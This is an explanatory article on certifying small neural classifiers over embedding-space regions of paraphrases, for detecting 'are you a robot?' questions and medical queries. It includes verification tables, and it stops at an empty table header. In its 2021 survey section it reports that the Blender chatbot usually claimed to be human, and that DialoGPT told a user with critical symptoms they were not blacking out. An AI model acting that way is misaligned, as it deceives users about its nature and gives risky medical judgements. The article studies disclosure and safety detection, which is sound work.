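# Certifying classifiers that detect "are you a robot?" questions and medical queries over regions of paraphrases

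## What is proved when a text classifier is certified

A text classifier is a program that sorts sentences into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Developers usually test one by running it on a few thousand labelled sentences and counting the mistakes. The test covers only those sentences, but people can phrase the same question in many ways. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot is a machine may type "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or something that no test author thought of.

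Formal verification is an attempt to replace a list of test inputs with a proof that a neural network assigns the same class to every point in a region, meaning a continuous set of possible inputs. The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. Researchers developed the technique mainly on images, where it fits well because slightly changing an image's pixel values gives another image. A region around one photograph's pixel values is therefore also a set of images. This doesn't hold for sentences, since there is no sentence halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a robt?".

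In a small group of studies, researchers tried to apply the technique to text anyway, using one classifier that detects questions about whether a chatbot is a machine and another that detects medical questions. Marco Casadio of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh led most of this work. The first study, *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, by Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), appeared in June 2022 and proved very little. *ANTONIO*, by Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), packaged the procedure as a software library in May 2023. The fullest account is *NLP verification*, by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), a journal article published in April 2025. Its preprint, *NLP Verification*, by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), dates from March 2024. The latest paper, *Beyond Red-Teaming*, by Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), came out in May 2026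 and applied the method to filters for toxic text. Luca Arnaboldi co-authored all of these papers, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Which part of the system the proof covers

The classifiers in these studies have two parts. The first is an encoder, E, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers use an existing encoder unchanged, in most experiments a version of Sentence-BERT, which produces 384 numbers per sentence. The set of all such lists is the embedding space. The second part is a much smaller network, N, which takes the embedding and outputs a score for each class. The classifier picks the class with the higher score. The complete classifier is written N(E(s)) for a sentence s.

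Only N goes to the verifier, because the encoder is too large. In 2023 Casadio and colleagues compared BERT, which has 110 million adjustable parameters and is a small language model by current standards, with the strongest verifier of the time, which could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes. In the later preprint, they put the limit at tens of millions of parameters. Verifiers reached such sizes on convolutional networks, which process images. Encoders are transformers, which are harder to analyse, so even the smallest encoder in the preprint may be out of reach, although its 22 million parameters may be within that limit. One early attempt to verify transformers directly got no further than three layers. The network N in the main experiments has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and 2 outputs, or about 4,200 parameters.

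This division of labour has a cost. If E places a sentence in the wrong neighbourhood, no proof about N can repair the mistake.

### The pipeline

The procedure starts from a training sentence of the class of interest, for example "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". A program then produces altered versions of it, called perturbations. Some perturbations change characters to imitate typing errors ("Are you a ronot?"). Others drop, repeat or reorder words ("Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?") or change the verb. For full paraphrases, Casadio and colleagues used the language models Polyjuice, a rewriting tool built on GPT-2, and Vicuna, a chatbot that they instructed to rephrase each sentence five times. The method assumes that an altered version still belongs to the class of the original, but nothing at this step enforces that.

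Next, the encoder turns the sentence and its perturbations into points in embedding space. It is trained to put sentences of similar meaning close together, and it does so approximately.

The researchers then rotate the data, because they will next draw boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and such boxes fit badly around points that lie along a diagonal. For example, if sentences are spread along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the smallest such box around them is the whole unit square, which is nearly all empty. After a 45-degree rotation, the same sentences fit in a thin box along one axis. In higher dimensions, the researchers find the rotation with the singular value decomposition. This factorises the matrix X of embeddings, one sentence per row, as $X = U\Sigma V^*$, where the columns of V are the directions along which the data vary most. Multiplying X by V aligns those directions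 with the axes.

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues drew a single box around all their training questions of the "are you a robot?" kind, and 7.25% of the unrelated test sentences also fell inside it. Rotating the box made it tighter, which reduced that share to 0.78% but also reduced the share of true test questions inside it from 74.26% to 54.90%.

Rotation alone discards no information. Kezins and colleagues point out that applying the same rotation to a linear classifier's weights leaves every score unchanged. Information is lost in the next step, when principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variation, 30 in the main experiments, and drops the rest. Two sentences that differ only in the dropped directions then become the same point. The proof remains valid because every new sentence passes through the same fixed reduction before it reaches N. The reduction is meant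 to make verification easier. In the 2022 study, the verifier proved no boxes in 384 dimensions, but proved two small ones after the researchers cut the dimensions to 30.

Now comes the box. For each dimension j, it runs from the smallest to the largest value that any of the embedded sentences takes there:

$$B = \{\,x : \min_i X_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i X_{ij} \text{ for every dimension } j\,\}$$

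An original sentence and its six word-level perturbations give seven points, which define one box. The 3,400 training questions about robots therefore give 3,400 boxes, which the papers call "hyper-rectangles" or "semantic subspaces". For comparison, the researchers also draw cubes, which need no perturbations. Each cube contains every point that differs from one embedded sentence by at most a fixed amount ε in each dimension.

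The convex hull, the shape a rubber skin would take if stretched around the points, fits more tightly than a box, but the time needed to compute it grows like the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions. For the 1,904 training questions of the 2022 study in 384 dimensions, that is on the order of 10^630 steps. Boxes take almost no time to compute, and every verifier accepts them, but they enclose more empty space. A box drawn around seven sentences in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, at most seven of which can hold one of those sentences.

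A box around many sentences may also contain sentences of the wrong class. To remedy this, Casadio and colleagues either split the class into clusters and box each cluster separately, or shrink the box. For each unwanted sentence inside, the shrinking algorithm moves one wall just past it, choosing the wall whose move loses the fewest wanted sentences. Casadio and colleagues concede that close variants of an unwanted sentence may remain inside the shrunken box, and that if N classifies those variants correctly, no verifier can prove that N assigns the whole box to one class.

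Ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes verification over such boxes, so the researchers adapt the training as well. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which the network does badly and then training it on them. The usual search, projected gradient descent, stays within a cube around each example. Region-based adversarial training keeps it within the box instead:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_B\left[\,x_t + \gamma \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\,\right]$$

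L is the loss, which measures how badly N classifies the point x when the correct class is y. Each step moves every coordinate in the direction that raises the loss. Because a box may be wide in one dimension and thin in another, the step size γ is a list with one entry per dimension (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry). The projection moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest boundary. Training then adjusts N to classify the resulting point correctly. The search is a heuristic, so its failure to find a misclassified point does not prove that the box contains none.

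That is the job of the last step. The verifier receives N, a box B and the intended class c, and tries to prove this statement:

*For every x in B, N(x) = c.*

With two classes, this means that the score for c is higher than the other score at every point of the box B. The classifier will therefore assign a sentence s to class c if its embedding E(s) lies in B. The statement implies nothing about sentences whose embeddings lie outside the box, or about what s means.

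### A worked example

Suppose the embedding space has two dimensions, a and b, and N is the formula 3a + 2b − 1.5. The classifier flags a text as an "are you a robot?" question if its score is positive. Three phrasings of the question embed at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). Their scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, so the classifier flags all three.

The box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in a and from 0.6 to 0.9 in b. Since the score rises with both a and b, it is lowest at the corner where both are smallest, (0.2, 0.6). The score there is 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.3. This proves that the score is positive at all of the infinitely many points in the box.

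If we change −1.5 to −1.9, the three phrasings score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The classifier still flags them all, so it would get full marks on a test made of these sentences. But the score at the corner (0.2, 0.6) is now −0.1, so the proof fails. None of the three sentences lies at that corner, and quite possibly no sentence in any language does.

Region-based adversarial training would deal with this case. The search would reach the corner, and training on that point might raise the constant back to −1.5, which would let the proof succeed. That change would also raise the score of the point (0.1, 0.7), which is outside the box, from −0.2 to 0.2. If an unrelated sentence embeds there, the classifier would now raise a false alarm.

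With −1.5 unchanged, we can add two more sentences to the space. The first has nothing to do with robots, but the encoder places it at (0.3, 0.7), inside the box. It scores 0.8, and the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly flag it. The second is a genuine phrasing of the question, but the encoder places it at (0.1, 0.5), outside the box. It scores −0.2, so the classifier misses it. The proof is still correct in both cases because it covers only the points in the box.

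If the perturbations had included the missed phrasing, the box would have extended down to (0.1, 0.5), where the score is negative, and the proof would have failed until someone retrained the network.

### The embedding gap and how the studies measure it

Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Strictly, the term means that the encoder has no inverse, since most points are not the embedding of any sentence. They also use it for any distortion the encoder introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together. In the example, the empty corner illustrates the strict sense, and the two extra sentences illustrate the looser one.

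Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term even more broadly, for the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about a network with a property that people can state in their own terms. The gap is closed in their example, where a small network steers a simulated car and the "embedding" is a formula that rescales a position x in metres to (x + 4)/8. The condition "within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road" becomes the interval from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and anyone can convert it back. No formula turns "every way of asking whether you are a robot" into a set of vectors, so the box is a guess at that set.

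Because the gap will not close, Casadio and colleagues measure it in their 2024 preprint using three percentages, defined for a collection of boxes $B_1, \dots, B_l$.

The verified share ("verifiability" in the papers) is the percentage of boxes for which the proof succeeds. With $v_i = 1$ if the verifier proves box i and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{verified share} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} v_i$$

The single box of the example gives 100% with the constant −1.5 and 0% with −1.9.

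Coverage ("generalisability") asks how many sentences the boxes catch. Let T be the embeddings of a chosen set of test sentences that do belong to the class:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lvert T \cap (B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_l)\rvert}{\lvert T\rvert}$$

If T consists of the missed phrasing at (0.1, 0.5) and one more at (0.3, 0.8), coverage is 50%. The result depends on who chose T and how, and on whether the union includes every box or only the proved ones, since only a proved box guarantees anything. Coverage is needed alongside the verified share because shrinking the boxes until each holds little more than its original sentence can push the verified share towards 100%.

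The embedding error concerns sentences that should not be there. Let W be the embeddings of test sentences from other classes:

$$\text{embedding error} = \frac{1}{l}\,\bigl\lvert\{\,i : W \cap B_i \neq \emptyset\,\}\bigr\rvert$$

In the example, the embedding error is 100%, because the only box contains the unrelated sentence at (0.3, 0.7). The measure counts boxes, so a box with one unrelated sentence counts as much as a box with fifty. An embedding error of zero means that none of the unrelated sentences tested fell into a box. Others still could, because nobody can list the sentences that a box contains. The same problem arises when a proof fails. Kezins and colleagues could locate the points where their classifiers went wrong, but could not turn those points back into text.

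### Complete and incomplete verifiers

In the worked example the proof took one line of arithmetic. That works for any linear score in any number of dimensions: in each dimension, pick whichever end of the box lowers the score, then add everything up. With weights $w_j$, lower and upper walls $l_j$ and $u_j$ and a constant $k$, the lowest score is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_j \min(w_j l_j,\; w_j u_j) + k$$

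Kezins and colleagues verify their classifiers with this formula alone, because the part they examine is a single linear layer. The squashing function that follows it always rises with the score, so it doesn't move the lowest point. The networks of Casadio and colleagues have a hidden layer of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each unit puts a kink in the score, so the lowest value may lie well away from any corner, and finding it requires a dedicated verifier.

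Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a point in the box that gets the wrong class. Marabou, the complete verifier in these studies, considers two cases for each hidden unit, z above zero and z below zero, and the problem is linear within each combination of cases. With 128 hidden units there are up to 2^128 combinations, so the verifier has to discard most of them early. An incomplete verifier such as ERAN avoids the cases by computing an outer estimate of the scores that the box can produce. If every score in the estimate gives the right class, the proof is valid. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the estimate may be too loose. The crudest method of this kind tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Given an x between 0 and 1, it concludes that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0.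 Papers that use solver vocabulary write UNSAT when no counterexample exists, which is the good outcome, and SAT when one does.

The share of boxes verified depends considerably on the verifier. Casadio and colleagues ran several verifiers on the same boxes for one medical-question network. ERAN proved 57.36% of the boxes and Marabou proved 82.24%, so ERAN failed to prove a true statement for about a quarter of the boxes. α,β-CROWN, which combines estimates with case splitting, proved 88.41%. Marabou is a complete verifier, so in principle no other verifier can prove more boxes. It must therefore have left at least 6% of them undecided, presumably because it ran out of time.

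## Detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine

A 2018 California law calls for bots used in sales and election campaigns to disclose that they are bots. Chatbots learn largely from conversations between people, who rarely say they are machines, so a developer who wants a chatbot to admit that it is one has to supply examples of users asking. Gros, Li and Yu (2021) compiled 6,800 English sentences for this purpose in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, and Casadio and colleagues later used them for verification.

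### How the sentences were made and labelled

Each sentence has one of three labels. A sentence is positive if "I am a machine" would clearly be an appropriate reply, and negative if that reply would be out of place or would not answer the user. The third label, "ambiguous if clarify", is for sentences where it is unclear whether the chatbot should bring up its identity. The dataset has 2,720 positive, 3,400 negative and 680 ambiguous sentences.

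All the positive sentences come from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. A toy version in the paper has two openings ("are you a" and "am i talking to a") and six nouns ("robot", "chatbot", "computer", "human", "person", "real person"), which gives twelve questions. The real grammar has over 150 rules and can produce more than 100,000 strings, although after the first few thousand, most new ones differ from an earlier one only by a small edit or misspelling.

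Gros and colleagues wrote the first version of the grammar by hand. To get beyond their own phrasing, they asked 34 people, first colleagues and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for questions that ask whether one is talking to a machine and for sentences that merely resemble such questions. They used the resulting sentences, about 390 in all, to extend the grammar. About 40% of the answers did not fit the requested label, either because the worker misunderstood the task or because the sentence was ambiguous.

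Negative sentences need to be difficult to classify. If they were all ordinary small talk, a classifier could score well by flagging anything that contains "robot" or "are you a", but it would also flag "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?". Gros and colleagues drew 680 negative sentences at random from three existing collections of conversations. They picked another 1,360, such as "yes, I am a people person. Do you?", from the same collections because they shared distinctive words with positive sentences.

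They used 70% of the sentences for training and 15% each for validation and testing. They split the grammar instead of splitting the sentences at random, which would have put near-copies of the same question in different parts of the data. The most common phrasings within a rule may occur in all three parts, but each rarer phrasing occurs in only one.

Even so, the test questions come from the same grammar as the training questions. To measure the effect of this, Gros and colleagues collected 370 new sentences from 31 more workers. A classifier built on BERT got 95.5% of the ordinary test sentences right and 89.5% of the new ones. They also tried using the grammar itself as a classifier, counting a sentence as positive if the grammar can produce it. This caught only 47.6% of the new positive sentences, even though the grammar covers 100,000 ways to ask the question. The instructions had,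 however, encouraged the new workers to be creative.

### Which sentences were hard to label

Gros and colleagues wrote a labelling guide with over 35 categories but still describe many of their decisions as debatable. They label "are you a mother?" and "do you have feelings?" negative because a machine would not fully answer either question just by saying it is a machine, and because labelling them positive would require deciding which topics belong only to humans. "Are you a nice person?" is positive, but "are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous because the user may already know it is a robot and only be asking whether it is nice. They label "are you a boy robot or a girl robot?" negative because they consider this user certain that it is a robot. "You sound robotic" and home-made Turing tests such as "if you are human, tell me your shoe size" are also ambiguous.

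One person did most of the label review and grammar writing, so the boundaries between labels partly reflect that person's judgement. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may be labelling errors. For example, BERT classified "are you sure you're a human not a robot" as ambiguous, while the label is positive, and Gros and colleagues accept that BERT could be right. In other cases the classifier was clearly wrong. BERT gave "r u a machine" a probability of less than one in 10,000 of being positive, apparently because the "r u" spelling appeared only in the validation data.

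### What assistants and chatbots answered in 2021

In January 2021, Gros and colleagues put 100 positive phrasings to Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. They typed the questions to rule out speech recognition errors. They also tested Blender, a research chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, once in its default configuration and once with a persona that included the line "i am a chatbot that knows i am not a person". The table shows the number of responses of each kind.

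| Response | Alexa | Google Assistant | Blender | Blender with chatbot persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed being a machine | 15 | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| On topic, but no confirmation | 1 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| "I don't know", or declined to answer | 62 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant | 20 | 14 | 10 | 27 |
| Claimed to be human | 2 | 0 | 70 | 28 |

In thirteen of its fifteen confirmations, Alexa compared itself to an aurora borealis, which a user could easily take for a joke. Blender usually claimed to be human, as expected of a system trained on human conversation. The persona helped, but in 25 cases Blender claimed to be both a chatbot and a human in the same reply.

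The test counts all 100 phrasings equally, but real users ask "Are you human?" far more often than the rare ones, so Gros and colleagues warn against concluding that Alexa failed to identify itself 85% of the time. The systems are also old, since the test took place nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. The results do show that a system could handle the common wording and still fail on many others.

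Users seem to prefer a direct answer. In a survey with 96 usable responses per reply, people rated the appropriateness of "I am a chatbot" 6.3 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for "I am human" and 2.6 for "Sorry, I don't know".

### Why the verification studies merged two labels

Casadio and colleagues put the positive and ambiguous sentences into one class of 3,400, which happens to equal the number of negative sentences. They wrote in 2022 that they would rather have a chatbot identify itself without being asked than fail to do so when asked. In the journal article they call this "better be safe than sorry", since missing a question may break the law, whereas a false alarm annoys the user.

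Merging the positive and ambiguous classes also removes many of the disputes over labels. Gros and colleagues list BERT's 15 worst errors on the validation set, and in 11 of them it confused positive with ambiguous, an error that can't occur once the classes are merged. The boundary with the negative class remains unclear, as insults such as "Are you a chump?" show.

However, the merged class also includes sentences that do not ask whether the user is talking to a machine, such as "you are a nice person" and "you sound robotic". A proof for a region around one of these sentences guarantees that the classifier will flag a remark that may not call for disclosure.

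### From one large region to one region per sentence

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues wanted each region to enclose many different questions, but the two regions they could verify held only six and three sentences. The three were "who am i chatting with?", the same question with "iwth" for "with", and the same question without its question mark. So the successful proofs covered typing errors in a single question, and they worked only for networks trained for robustness.

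Cubes had done no better in the original 384 dimensions. The largest cubes that the verifier could prove extended 0.001 in each dimension from the sentence at their centre. The closest sentences in the dataset were 0.05 apart, so such a cube probably contains no other sentence.

The later experiments therefore use one region per sentence. Casadio and colleagues published their first results in 2023, for four networks and three kinds of region, to demonstrate the ANTONIO library. Their journal article repeats these figures and adds five more kinds of region and two more networks. The baseline network, which has two layers and 30 inputs and was not trained for robustness, classified an average of 93.57% of the test sentences correctly over five training runs. BERT scored higher, at 95.5%, although it had the harder task of separating three labels.

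For each sentence of the merged class, the researchers built seven regions. One encloses the sentence and five versions with altered characters, and another encloses it and six versions with altered words. The other five each use a single kind of typing error: a deleted, inserted, repeated, replaced or swapped character. Around each sentence they also drew a cube that extends 0.05 in every direction, which gives it roughly the same volume as the character and word regions.

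The article reports 3,400 regions of each kind, but its other figures imply 2,890. For example, it reports 14,450 character-level perturbations at five per sentence, and the total volume of the cubes is 2,890 times the volume of one. The lower figure is 85% of 3,400, which matches the training and validation sentences combined. The percentages below are as published.

### How many regions the verifiers proved

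Each table cell gives the share of regions proved by Marabou, the complete verifier, followed by the share proved by ERAN, which relies on estimates. The columns are the baseline network, two networks trained with extra sentences, and three networks trained adversarially on different regions.

| Regions (% proved, Marabou / ERAN) | Baseline | Extra sentences: characters | Extra sentences: words | Adversarial: character regions | Adversarial: word regions | Adversarial: cubes |
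|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1.79 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.00 | 7.37 / 0.00 | 12.17 / 0.04 | 18.46 / 0.12 |
| Words, mixed | 11.69 / 1.80 | 13.90 / 0.24 | 11.30 / 0.24 | 41.93 / 8.97 | 45.12 / 10.75 | 41.93 / 10.16 |
| Characters, mixed | 4.88 / 0.87 | 8.49 / 0.00 | 3.87 / 0.00 | 30.41 / 4.43 | 25.82 / 4.05 | 21.99 / 4.18 |
| Character deleted | 4.35 / 1.62 | 7.92 / 0.51 | 4.05 / 0.42 | 30.23 / 4.81 | 25.39 / 4.36 | 20.32 / 4.04 |
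| Character inserted | 9.72 / 2.63 | 13.67 / 1.38 | 8.27 / 0.31 | 38.20 / 9.86 | 33.85 / 8.60 | 28.13 / 8.91 |
| Character repeated | 9.46 / 1.66 | 15.50 / 1.09 | 8.84 / 0.57 | 45.87 / 11.30 | 37.45 / 9.52 | 32.83 / 10.17 |
| Character replaced | 5.65 / 0.94 | 9.56 / 0.35 | 5.71 / 0.25 | 32.74 / 6.91 | 26.87 / 6.81 | 23.52 / 6.52 |
| Characters swapped | 8.07 / 2.07 | 11.88 / 1.06 | 7.72 / 0.92 | 36.62 / 8.51 | 30.99 / 7.45 | 26.74 / 7.36 |
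| Test accuracy (%) | 93.57 | 93.20 | 94.59 | 92.51 | 92.37 | 92.24 |

Marabou verified the baseline network on between 4% and 12% of the perturbation regions, and ERAN verified it on less than 3%. A network can therefore classify more than 90% of test sentences correctly even when a verifier can prove it correct throughout very few regions.

The size of a region explains only part of the difference. The mixed word regions have a slightly larger average volume than the cubes, yet Marabou verified over six times as many of them. Casadio and colleagues attribute this to shape, because a region fitted to actual variants of a sentence devotes less of its volume to points that resemble none of them. Volume also doesn't explain why the verified share for insertion is more than twice that for deletion, since their regions are about equally large.

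Verification almost always failed on much larger regions. When the researchers divided the class into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a region around each, ERAN verified at most 1.33% of the regions for the baseline network, and adversarial training on these regions did not raise that figure. They report no cluster results for Marabou, a complete verifier that might have done somewhat better.

### What adversarial training adds

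Region-based adversarial training greatly increased the share of regions proved. The best result was 45.87%, for repeated characters and the network trained on the mixed character regions, compared with 9.46% for the baseline. Test accuracy fell from 93.57% to 92.51%. For the same network and regions, ERAN proved 11.30%, so it missed at least three quarters of the regions for which a proof exists.

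Training helps most on regions similar to the ones the network was trained on. The network trained on character regions has the highest verified share for every kind of character region, and the networks trained on word regions and on cubes likewise have the highest shares for theirs. A developer who knows which variations to expect can train for them.

Casadio and colleagues go further and argue that knowledge of the perturbations is key to the success of this training, but it matters less in their results on this dataset. Training on cubes, which uses no perturbations, raises the verified share of the mixed word regions from 11.69% to 41.93%, and training on the word regions themselves raises it to 45.12%. Cubes therefore account for about nine tenths of the gain. For the mixed character regions they account for about two thirds, raising the share from 4.88% to 21.99%, compared with 30.41%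 for training that uses perturbations. Most of the benefit seems to come from adversarial training on regions of roughly the right size, with a further benefit from the right shape.

### Does adding altered sentences lower the verified share?

Data augmentation is a simpler way to make a network robust. The researchers add the altered sentences to the training data and train as usual, without searching for the worst points in a region. Casadio and colleagues conclude that data augmentation "actually decreases" the verified share.

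ERAN's figures support this, but Marabou's do not. Under ERAN, both augmented networks score below the baseline on all seven kinds of perturbation region. Under Marabou, the network with added character-level variants scores above the baseline on all seven, for instance with 15.50% against 9.46% for repeated characters and 13.90% against 11.69% for mixed words, and below it only on cubes. The network with added word-level variants scores below the baseline on six of the seven, but by less than 1.5 percentage points each time.

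Each verifier's figure is a minimum for the share of regions in which the network is always right, so where the verifiers disagree, Marabou's higher figure is closer to the true share. The drop under ERAN shows that the augmented networks are harder to analyse by estimation, not that they misclassify points in more regions. They may be harder to analyse because they fit the training data more closely and their scores change more abruptly between sentences.

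The claim is wrong for character-level augmentation on this dataset, at least under Marabou. The practical advice still holds, because adversarial training on character regions reached 45.87%, compared with 15.50% for augmentation. A developer who chose a network by test accuracy alone would have picked the one with added word-level variants, which has the highest accuracy of the six, 94.59%, but one of the lowest verified shares.

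### The distance from 100% recognition

Casadio and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to comply with disclosure laws, the part of a chatbot that recognises "are you a robot?" questions "must be 100% accurate". None of the networks meets this standard, even on the ordinary test sentences. With the best combination of network and region, more than half the regions remain unproved.

Only missed questions matter under the "better safe than sorry" standard, but overall accuracy also counts false alarms. In a later experiment in the journal article, the baseline network caught 91.29% of the test questions in the merged class, but only 71.86% when typing errors, word changes and paraphrasing had altered the test sentences. Adversarial training on regions that combine all three kinds of change raised these figures to 98.63% and 94.66%, a big improvement by this standard but still short of 100%. It also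 produced more false alarms, raising the share of flagged test sentences that were negative from about 4% to about 15%.

Proving the classifier correct on every region would still not guarantee that it detects every "are you a robot?" question, because a new typing error can put a question outside all of the regions. The region for repeated characters encloses the variants that the program generated, but a variant with a different doubled letter can fall outside it.

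### What an unproved region means

The classifier may be right about every sentence that falls in a region Marabou failed to verify. Marabou may have timed out, or it may have found a misclassified point that corresponds to no sentence.

The baseline network missed 28% of the altered test questions, so a fair number of its unproved regions probably contain a real variant that it gets wrong, which rules out a proof. The failures therefore cannot safely be dismissed as artefacts of empty space. Running the network on the handful of sentences that define each region could separate these cases from the other failures and would take almost no time. The published tables give only the share of regions proved, so they do not distinguish a region that contains a real missed question from one where Marabou ran out of time.

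For simple typing errors, testing every variant could replace the proof. The perturbation rules leave the first and last letters of a word alone and skip words of fewer than three letters, so only five letters in "Are you a robot?" can be doubled. A developer can run all five variants through the complete classifier, including the encoder. If it flags all five, it
 handles this kind of error in this question, and the developer hasn't had to assume anything about what a region contains. A proof over a region is worth the extra work only if the region also contains phrasings that nobody thought to generate.

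## Detecting medical questions

The second classifier in these studies detects medical questions. Abercrombie and Rieser assembled the data for it in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (2022), and Rieser later co-authored the ANTONIO paper and the journal article. They wanted chatbots to recognise how serious a medical question is and to limit the risk of their replies. In one of their examples, a chatbot approved of mixing the sedative Xanax with alcohol, which is potentially disastrous. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a yearly contest for verification software, still describes a benchmark built partly on their dataset.

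### Where the questions came from

Abercrombie and Rieser took the titles of posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice and verified health professionals often answer. They used titles because people write short messages to chatbots, whereas the body of a post usually runs to several sentences. They dropped posts with images, videos or links, used a program to pick out the questions, and removed the remaining non-questions by hand. This left 1,417 medical questions, averaging 11 tokens (words or parts of words).

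The 1,500 non-medical questions came from randomly selected Reddit posts, which went through the same steps. Nobody searched for non-medical questions that resemble medical ones, whereas Gros and colleagues chose many of the negative sentences in the robot dataset for their resemblance to positive ones.

### Seriousness, risk and who did the labelling

The grading scheme comes from the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020), a framework for governing chatbots in healthcare, which adapted it from a scheme for medical software. It combines the seriousness of the user's condition with what the chatbot does about it:

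| Condition | Gives general information | Recommends next steps | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I (low) | I (low) | II (moderate) |
| Serious | I (low) | II (moderate) | III (high) |
| Critical | II (moderate) | III (high) | IV (very high) |

A question on its own therefore has a degree of seriousness but no risk level from I to IV. "Ridiculous question: what is worse for you, hot dogs or cocaine?" is non-serious, and "Help with a mole" is serious. One critical question came from someone who almost blacks out when standing up quickly and then has a headache for hours. DialoGPT, a research chatbot, told this person that they were not blacking out. That reply counts as a diagnosis, so the exchange is at level IV. Fewer than 3% of DialoGPT's replies reached level III or IV, mainly because more than half were too incoherent or irrelevant to grade.

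An advanced nurse practitioner from Scotland's public health service graded the questions, and three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk graded each question in a subset. Abercrombie and Rieser measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a question is medical, alpha was 0.74 between the nurse and individual crowdworkers, and 0.86 between the nurse and the crowdworkers' combined answers. On how serious a question is, the figures were 0.42 and 0.58. They conclude that crowdworkers may be reliable enough to identify medical questions, but that grading seriousness needs expertise. Because they had only one expert, they could not measure how closely professionals agree with each other.

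### The original classifier never recognised an emergency

Abercrombie and Rieser then trained classifiers built on BERT, using five random splits of the data. When the classifier only had to separate medical from non-medical questions, it found 97% of the medical ones, and 91% of the questions it flagged were medical. When it also had to grade seriousness, it never predicted "serious" or "critical". The table sums the test results of the five runs.

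| True label | Predicted non-medical | Predicted non-serious | Predicted serious or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-medical | 709 | 54 | 0 |
| Non-serious | 36 | 571 | 0 |
| Serious | 1 | 74 | 0 |
| Critical | 0 | 15 | 0 |

One of the critical messages it graded as non-serious was "Feeling I might faint at any moment, dizzyness, lightheadedness". Abercrombie and Rieser warn that such errors can be very serious and urge caution in automating these tasks.

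The likely cause is a shortage of serious and critical examples. If the test sets are typical, the whole dataset contains about 150 serious and 30 critical questions, so a classifier can get most answers right without ever using either grade. Abercrombie and Rieser suspect that Reddit may also under-represent emergencies, and expect that people would ask a chatbot more urgent first-aid questions. They don't suggest that a system trained on their data would work well in the real world, and recommend that developers of deployed systems work with emergency consultants.

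The same table shows that the classifier did better at simply detecting medical questions. It labelled 89 of the 90 serious and critical cases as medical of some kind, compared with 571 of the 607 non-serious ones. Its failure on emergencies was therefore mainly in judging how serious they were.

### What the verification study merged

Casadio and colleagues put all the medical questions into one class because the two higher grades of seriousness were so scarce. They kept only questions that the expert had labelled as medical. Their experiments use 989 regions of each kind, one for each medical question in the training data. The lower number is about 70% of the 1,417 because some questions were set aside for testing, so one can infer little from it about how many the expert's labels excluded.

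After the merger, a successful proof shows that the classifier outputs "medical" throughout a region. It shows the same thing for the hot-dog question and for the question from the person about to faint. A chatbot that relies on this classifier can refuse both or send both to a doctor, but it can't tell them apart. Refusing is not always safe. Abercrombie and Rieser point out that a developer may want the chatbot to provide information in a critical situation, where saying nothing could do harm.

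The merged verified share also doesn't show which questions the proofs cover. In the best case reported below, Marabou proved 83.48% of the 989 regions and left about 163 unproved. If the training data contain serious and critical questions in the same proportion as the test sets, about 130 of the regions surround such questions, and all of them could be among the unproved ones. This is unlikely because BERT recognized serious questions well, but BERT was a different classifier, and only a separate count for each grade would show how many of these regions were proved.

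### How the regions differ from those for robot questions

Casadio and colleagues used the same typing errors as before, but only three of the six word-level changes. They left out negation because it can turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", whose label is unclear. They also left out changes of tense and number because many of the questions, such as "peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help", contain no verb.

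The researchers replaced the word regions with regions built from full rewrites by Polyjuice, a tool designed to produce counterfactuals, which are variants that may differ from the original in meaning. Its eight kinds of edit include negation, according to *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023), so it can reintroduce the change that the researchers had excluded. *AutoCAD* (2022) notes that people still have to label what Polyjuice produces. The merged class offers some protection, because a question about a different symptom is still medical.

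The Polyjuice regions are much larger than the others, with about 200 times the average volume of the cubes. In 30 dimensions, though, a box only has to be about 19% wider in every direction to have 200 times the volume.

### How many regions the verifiers proved

The baseline network has the same size and encoder as the one for robot questions, and classified 94.49% of the test questions correctly. Each cell again gives the share proved by Marabou, then the share proved by ERAN.

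| Regions (% proved, Marabou / ERAN) | Baseline | Extra sentences: characters | Extra sentences: Polyjuice | Adversarial: character regions | Adversarial: Polyjuice regions | Adversarial: cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
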